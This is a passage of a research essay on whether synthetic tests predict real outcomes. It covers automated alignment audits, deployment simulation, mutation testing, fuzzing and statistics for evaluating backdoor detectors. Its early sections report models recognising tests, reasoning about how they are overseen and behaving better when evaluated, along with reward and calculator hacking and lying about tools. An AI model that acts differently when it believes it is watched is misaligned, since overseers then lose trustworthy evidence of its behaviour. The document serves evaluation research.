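Some of the mismatch arose because the programs were unfamiliar with the simulator. After a little extra training on REALM data, REALM's average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875. The study warns that too much of this training can hide how well a program copes with new conditions, because it starts to repeat fixed movements.

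### Generated scenarios that a model may recognise

Language models need a different kind of environment, made mostly of text. In an automated audit, other language models write it:

1. A researcher describes a situation to explore, such as an assistant that finds evidence of fraud in a company's email.
2. An auditor model turns this into a detailed scenario. It plays the user and makes up the results when the tested model tries to use a tool, such as searching the email.
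3. The tested model responds, and the auditor adapts the scenario over several turns.
4. A judge model reads the conversation and scores the tested model's behaviour.

Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates conversations of this kind to look for serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining oversight. The auditor can vary the company, the people and the temptation, but every scenario is still a test. That feature stays fixed, as the coin's position did in CoinRun. If a model can recognise tests and behaves better in them, even thousands of recognisable scenarios will not show how it behaves in real use.

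A model that recognizes a test may look safer than it is because training has rewarded it for doing what graders want. It may also look more dangerous than it is if it treats an implausible scenario as fiction and acts out a misdeed that it would not commit if it believed the situation was real. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

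Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by taking conversations in which GPT-5.2 was the assistant and asking a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each was a test or real use. They also had monitors check GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated and for *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about how its behaviour was being overseen.

| Conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions evaluation | Metagaming |
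|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a new reply | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

These figures show how easy the tests were to recognise, but not how much recognising them changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. A model may also spot a test when asked about it, but not think about it otherwise. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the ordinary maths and coding tests too, yet its reasoning on them never mentioned an alignment evaluation.

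The copy of GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Researchers could remove these clues and see whether the model's behaviour changes. None of the tests was a Petri audit, so the rates may differ for scenarios that an auditor writes during the audit.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids most of these clues by keeping a real conversation and replacing only the last reply. Its forecasts were close to the actual rates of misbehaviour overall, but many of those rates change little from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues therefore compared it with simply predicting that each rate would match the previous model's.

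The researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change for only 11 of the 20, and it was no better on average. It did better on the kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11. The simulation is thus most useful when a new model behaves differently, though a developer cannot know beforehand which rates will change.

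Williams and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would produce the same rates of misbehaviour as real use. The mismatch between the two rates explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. These errors therefore came more from how OpenAI generated the new replies than from the age of the conversations. Any developer can run the same check on a current model before using the method on a new one.

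Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the files and websites it used may have changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with the company's coding agent, Codex.

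They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier results and read-only access to online services. A judge model then compared real and simulated continuations. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources. A different judge or the model being tested might still be able to tell the two apart.

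### Generated audits and public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private logs, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same approach on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies with the rates in actual use.

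The predictions were rough, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. They could still reveal new problems. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to real use, even on WildChat conversations much older than the model. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which agents work.

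Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri's generated audits. They collected replies from 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

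This is surprisingly close agreement between long scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour and everyday chats, 3% of which were only a greeting. Perhaps a model's behaviour in ordinary chats predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common faults such as making up facts may largely determine Petri's overall score. Scores from both methods followed a similar trend over time, so a model's release date might predict much of its rank.

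The agreement is good evidence that either method can rank models on general good behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that Petri can predict how often a model will deceive its users, because this comparison included no rates from real use. A separate ranking for each kind of misbehaviour would help decide between the explanations. That may be impossible for deception, because 10,000 ordinary chats could easily contain too few cases to rank the models. This scarcity is one reason researchers generate scenarios.

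## Designing and reading a transfer study

A transfer study runs methods on both synthetic and real instances to find out whether the synthetic results predict the real ones. Software engineers have done such studies since the 1990s because they too test their tools on planted flaws, inserting faults into working programs and checking which ones a tool finds. Because programmers keep records of the faults they fix, software engineers also have hundreds of real cases with known answers, which most safety researchers lack.

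### Inserted faults and real ones

A *mutant* is a copy of a program with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" turned into "at most". The *mutation score* of a set of tests is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Researchers often use this score as a proxy for the tests' ability to find real faults, which they usually cannot measure.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs with about 230,000 mutants. The real faults came from 1,179 changes that developers had labelled as fixes. The researchers kept a fault only if some test failed before the fix and passed after it, and if they could separate the fix from unrelated edits.

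One study tested whether mutants, which are copies of a program with small artificial faults, resemble real faults. For each real fault, the study took a set of tests that missed it and added one test that exposed it. If mutants resemble the fault, the added test should also detect at least one mutant that the original set missed. This happened for 73% of the faults. However, a test that runs new parts of a program tends to detect new mutants for that reason alone. Among added tests that ran new code, 94% detected a new mutant, compared with only 59% of those that ran no new code.

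Just and colleagues examined the 95 unmatched faults by hand. Stronger versions of the usual changes would have imitated 25 of them, and new kinds of change would have imitated 7 more. The researchers found no suitable change for the remaining 63, about 17% of all the faults. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm. Others involved surplus code or calling the wrong one of two similar functions. Generating more mutants of the usual kinds would not produce matches for these faults.

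Test sets with higher mutation scores also found more real faults, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. But larger test sets detect more mutants and more real faults because they contain more tests. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found correlations mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when the test sets varied in size, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 among sets of the same size. Ordinary accuracy confounds comparisons of image classifiers in the same way, so researchers calculate effective robustness.

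Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of test sets with the highest mutation scores to randomly chosen sets of the same size. For 138 of 231 Java faults and 59 of 68 C faults, the top sets were significantly more likely to expose the fault. A developer can therefore improve a test set by aiming for a very high mutation score, even though a small difference in score is weak evidence of which of two equally large sets is better.

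### Planted bugs that were too easy to reach

A *fuzzer* looks for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the planted bugs but none of the 50 or more publicly reported real bugs in the same programs.

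Part of this gap came from the set-up. Most of the real bugs are visible only with a special memory checker, which the experiment did not use. Another 17 bugs, in a network tool, appear only with command-line options that the fuzzers were not given.

The location of the bugs probably mattered too. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted ones were at most one step from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In one of these programs, two real bugs that the fuzzers could have detected were at least two functions away from such code. LAVA, which planted most of the bugs, inserts them along a path that the program has already been observed to take. This ensures that an input can trigger them, but it also makes them easier to find.

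Another weakness is that many of LAVA's bugs trigger when part of the input equals a number that also appears in the program. The standard fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs by itself, and 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in each program. Some newer bugs require three input values to satisfy an equation, but several fuzzers set two of the values to 0 or 1, which turned the equation back into a simple comparison.

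These results are good evidence that the planted bugs were easier to find than the real ones. But they cannot show whether the fuzzers' ranking transfers, because no fuzzer found any of the real bugs. To test a ranking, researchers need real cases that some methods solve and others do not. Such cases may appear as tools improve, since Bundt and colleagues mention a later experiment in which improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in one program.

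### A procedure

Someone who wants to know whether a backdoor detector's synthetic results predict its real ones could proceed as follows:

1. Name the real population and the kind of prediction. "Which of two detectors catches more backdoors in language models downloaded from public websites" is specific enough to test.
2. List the properties that the detector may exploit, such as a short trigger, a fixed response or traces of narrow fine-tuning.
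3. Build test models by several recipes that differ in these properties.
4. Match nuisance factors, which affect the score but are not under study. These include the base model, the length of training and how reliably the backdoor works, much as auditors match quirk expression rates.
5. Include a trivial baseline, such as a rule based on the overall size of the weights.
6. Hold out at least one whole recipe until the detector is final.
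7. Write down the predictions, then score a small set of real cases once.
8. Publish the result for every instance, with its recipe and properties.

The choice of recipes in step 3 can greatly affect how realistic the planted faults are. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared faults planted in a network's data or training code with faults planted directly in the trained network. Inputs that exposed the first kind were much more likely to expose the corresponding real fault than inputs that exposed the second kind. But each fault of the first kind requires training the network again, and other researchers have found the second kind 61 to 150 times faster to produce. A researcher with a small budget may therefore prefer the less realistic recipe.

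*RTLReviewBench* (2026) shows the value of matching in step 4. It tested 12 AI models as reviewers of hardware designs. It compared bugs that language models had made while writing the code with bugs inserted into the same 42 designs by changing a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 language-model bugs and 9 of 504 inserted bugs. Because both kinds of bug were in the same designs, the choice of designs cannot explain the difference. But all 12 reviewers saw the same designs, so a few difficult ones could account for much of it. The reviewers also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs. This error was more common than missing a bug, and better synthetic bugs would not have revealed it.

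Step 7 is still necessary even if synthetic cases look real. *WitnessGym* (2026) matched 700 inserted bugs with 700 historical ones from the same projects, with edits of similar size, and asked two language models to tell them apart. It also added obvious artificial marks to some of the inserted bugs to check that the models would notice them. It concludes that the inserted bugs resemble the historical ones. This kind of test can rule out crude giveaways, but a bug can look natural and still be in a place that is unusually easy to reach.

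The "real" set also needs to be checked for synthetic cases. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tested whether its results on inserted bugs carried over to a second collection, DebugBench, but describes that collection as synthetic too. Similar results on both would be evidence of transfer between two methods of making synthetic bugs, which is weaker than evidence of transfer to real bugs.

### The uncertainty in a correlation

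Suppose a study scores ten models on synthetic and real instances and finds a Pearson correlation of 0.76. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly Gaussian:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For r = 0.76, z is 0.996. With n = 10 models, its standard error is 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√7, or 0.378. The interval for z is 0.996 ± 1.96 × 0.378, which runs from 0.255 to 1.737. Converting both ends back gives correlations of about 0.25 and 0.94. The synthetic test could therefore be anywhere from nearly useless to nearly perfect for ranking models.

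A correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.89 with 26 models, as in the street-scene study, and about 0.64 to 0.84 with 70 models. These intervals assume that the models are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if several are versions of the same program.

Adding test images or prompts makes each model's score more precise, but it does not solve this problem because the plot still has only ten points.

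### Why more models per recipe help little

Test models from one recipe tend to give similar results, so they are not independent either. Suppose a researcher wants to know a detector's average score over many possible recipes, and tests it on k recipes with m models each. The *within-recipe correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between recipes. The number of independent models that would give an equally precise average is

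n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With six recipes, ten models per recipe and a within-recipe correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 60/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 11. The table shows other designs that take the same effort, and one that takes ten times as much.

| Recipes | Models per recipe | Total models | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 11.9 |
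| 12 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 40 |

Training 540 more models from the same six recipes adds the equivalent of one independent model. More models average out random variation between training runs, but not the differences between recipes. If three of the six recipes happen to suit the detector, training more models from them won't change that. The equivalent number of independent models cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 12 here, however many models each recipe produces.

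In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Questions about the same passage are related, and accounting for this made the standard error 3.05 times larger. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question when both answer the same questions. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference without requiring more data. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does both calculations, but it requires the separate results that researchers publish in step 8. With only six recipes, even a corrected error bar is rough, so readers should also see the score for each recipe.

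### A ranking that reverses on a held-out recipe

In this invented example, a researcher tests three backdoor detectors on 100 backdoored models from each of five recipes. The researcher sets each detector's threshold to flag 5% of clean models. Recipes 1 to 3 add the backdoor by briefly fine-tuning a finished model, recipe 4 mixes it into the model's ordinary training, and recipe 5 distils it from another model. The detectors' developers have never seen models from recipe 5.

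| Detector | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 | Recipe 4 | Average of 1–4 | Recipe 5 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 94% | 92% | 58% | 85% | 41% |
| B | 84% | 82% | 78% | 76% | 80% | 62% |
| C | 74% | 75% | 73% | 74% | 74% | 71% |

Detector A has the best average on the first four recipes but the worst score on the fifth, where the ranking of all three detectors reverses. A probably relies on a trace that brief fine-tuning leaves. Its low score on recipe 4 was a warning, but the average obscured it because the other three recipes all used fine-tuning. Averaging recipes 1 to 3 first, and then averaging the result with recipe 4, puts B in the lead with 79%, ahead of A with 76% and C with 74%.

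If the researcher had instead held out a random fifth of the models from recipes 1 to 4, A would have won again, because the held-out models would have come from the same recipes as the rest.

The reversal shows that the average is not enough to choose a detector. It does not prove that C is the best one for real backdoors, since recipe 5 may also be unlike them. A company that knows its suppliers only fine-tune finished models could reasonably choose A, while a company with no idea how an attacker would work has a good reason to prefer C. If the developers of A use recipe 5 to improve it, they will need a sixth recipe to test it fairly.

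### Mapping where each method works

A table by recipe still hides differences within each recipe. *Instance space analysis* replaces the recipes with measured properties of each instance. Smith-Miles and Muñoz, in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, describe it in six steps:

1. Run every method on every instance, and measure features of each instance that might make it easy or hard.
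2. Select the features most closely related to performance and combine them into two coordinates, so that each instance becomes a point on a map.
3. Train a model to predict from an instance's position which methods will do well on it.
4. Draw each method's *footprint*, the region where the evidence suggests that it performs well. Record the footprint's area, how densely instances fill it, and the share of them on which the method did well.
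5. Look for empty regions, and for features that explain where a method succeeds.
6. Generate instances to fill the gaps if necessary, and repeat from step 2.

They demonstrate it on two algorithms for university timetables, SACP and TSCS. The instances came from a random generator, from the same generator with settings adjusted to imitate real timetables, and from the University of Udine.

| Instances | SACP better | TSCS better | Tied |
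|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 475 | 957 | 3,060 |
| Imitating real ones | 1,613 | 1,442 | 631 |
| Real (Udine) | 8 | 10 | 3 |

TSCS won about two-thirds of the random instances that were not tied, but on the 21 realistic instances, SACP won 10 and TSCS won 8. That difference is too small to show which algorithm is better on realistic instances. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 81% of the time.

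Researchers can also place real instances on a map with synthetic ones, positioned by their features. Smith-Miles and Muñoz measured 32 features and used seven for their map, including the numbers of rooms and spare seats. If a real timetable falls among hundreds of synthetic ones on which SACP did better, that is some reason to choose SACP for it. If it falls in an empty region, the synthetic results give little guidance, and the researcher knows which kind of instance to generate next. Random instances typically fall near the centre of such a map, so a large random test set may cover very little of it.

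The map's usefulness depends on the features chosen for it. Two backdoored models with the same trigger length and share of poisoned data could occupy the same point but differ in an unmeasured property that a detector relies on. The method also needs many instances. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) applies it to tools that generate software tests, where instances are plentiful. A safety researcher with only 60 test models could start by plotting detection against one or two properties suspected of affecting it.

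### When real cases are few or missing

A handful of real cases can refute an optimistic prediction but cannot confirm one precisely. Suppose synthetic tests predict that a detector will catch 95% of real backdoors, but it catches only 4 out of 10. A result this bad would occur about three times in a million if the prediction were right, so the prediction is clearly wrong. But if the detector catches all of 20 real backdoors, its true rate could still be as low as 83%, the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval.

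When all 20 results are identical, the usual formula for an error bar gives an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using such formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

A study that compares rankings also needs more than a few methods. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how well three language models could trace faults in data systems to their causes. The models ranked in the same order on planted faults as on ten real incidents, but three models would do so by chance one time in six. The best model scored 43% on the planted faults and 70% on the real ones, so its score did not transfer. The real incidents also came from different fault families than the planted ones.

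Small sets of real cases are rarely random samples. Just and colleagues used only faults that developers had found and fixed and could expose with a test. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study that could reproduce only about 3% of the deep learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow. Bundt and colleagues warn that known bugs may favour tools similar to those that found them. A set of real backdoors found by existing detectors would have the same bias.

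With no real cases, the variation between recipes is the best guide. Suppose a detector has been tested on six recipes, and real backdoors are like a seventh drawn from the same pool. The chance that the detector does worse on real backdoors than on any of the six recipes is one in seven, because each of the seven is equally likely to be the worst. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since researchers choose recipes that are convenient and attackers may choose ones that are hard to detect. Even so, the lowest score across varied recipes is a more cautious forecast than the average.

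How informative a synthetic success or failure is depends on how hard the test is. Suppose that 30 of 100 new detectors would work on real backdoors. In an easy test, 27 of those 30 pass, but so do 35 of the other 70, perhaps by using a shortcut. A detector that passes then has a 44% chance of working, up from 30%, while one that fails has only an 8% chance, so failure is more informative than success. This part of the lower-bound argument for SynthSAEBench is sound, but only if the test is easy.

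In a hard test without shortcuts, perhaps only 12 of the 30 working detectors pass, along with 3 or 4 of the others. A pass then raises the chance that a detector works to about 77%, while a failure lowers it only to 21%. Researchers do not know these rates for a new test, but they can estimate whether it is easy or hard. If a trivial baseline passes, a detector's pass is only weak evidence that it works. If a detector fails, they can make the planted backdoor more obvious in steps and see whether the detector finds it. A detector that misses only the subtlest versions may still be useful, but it probably has a basic fault if it misses even the most obvious one.
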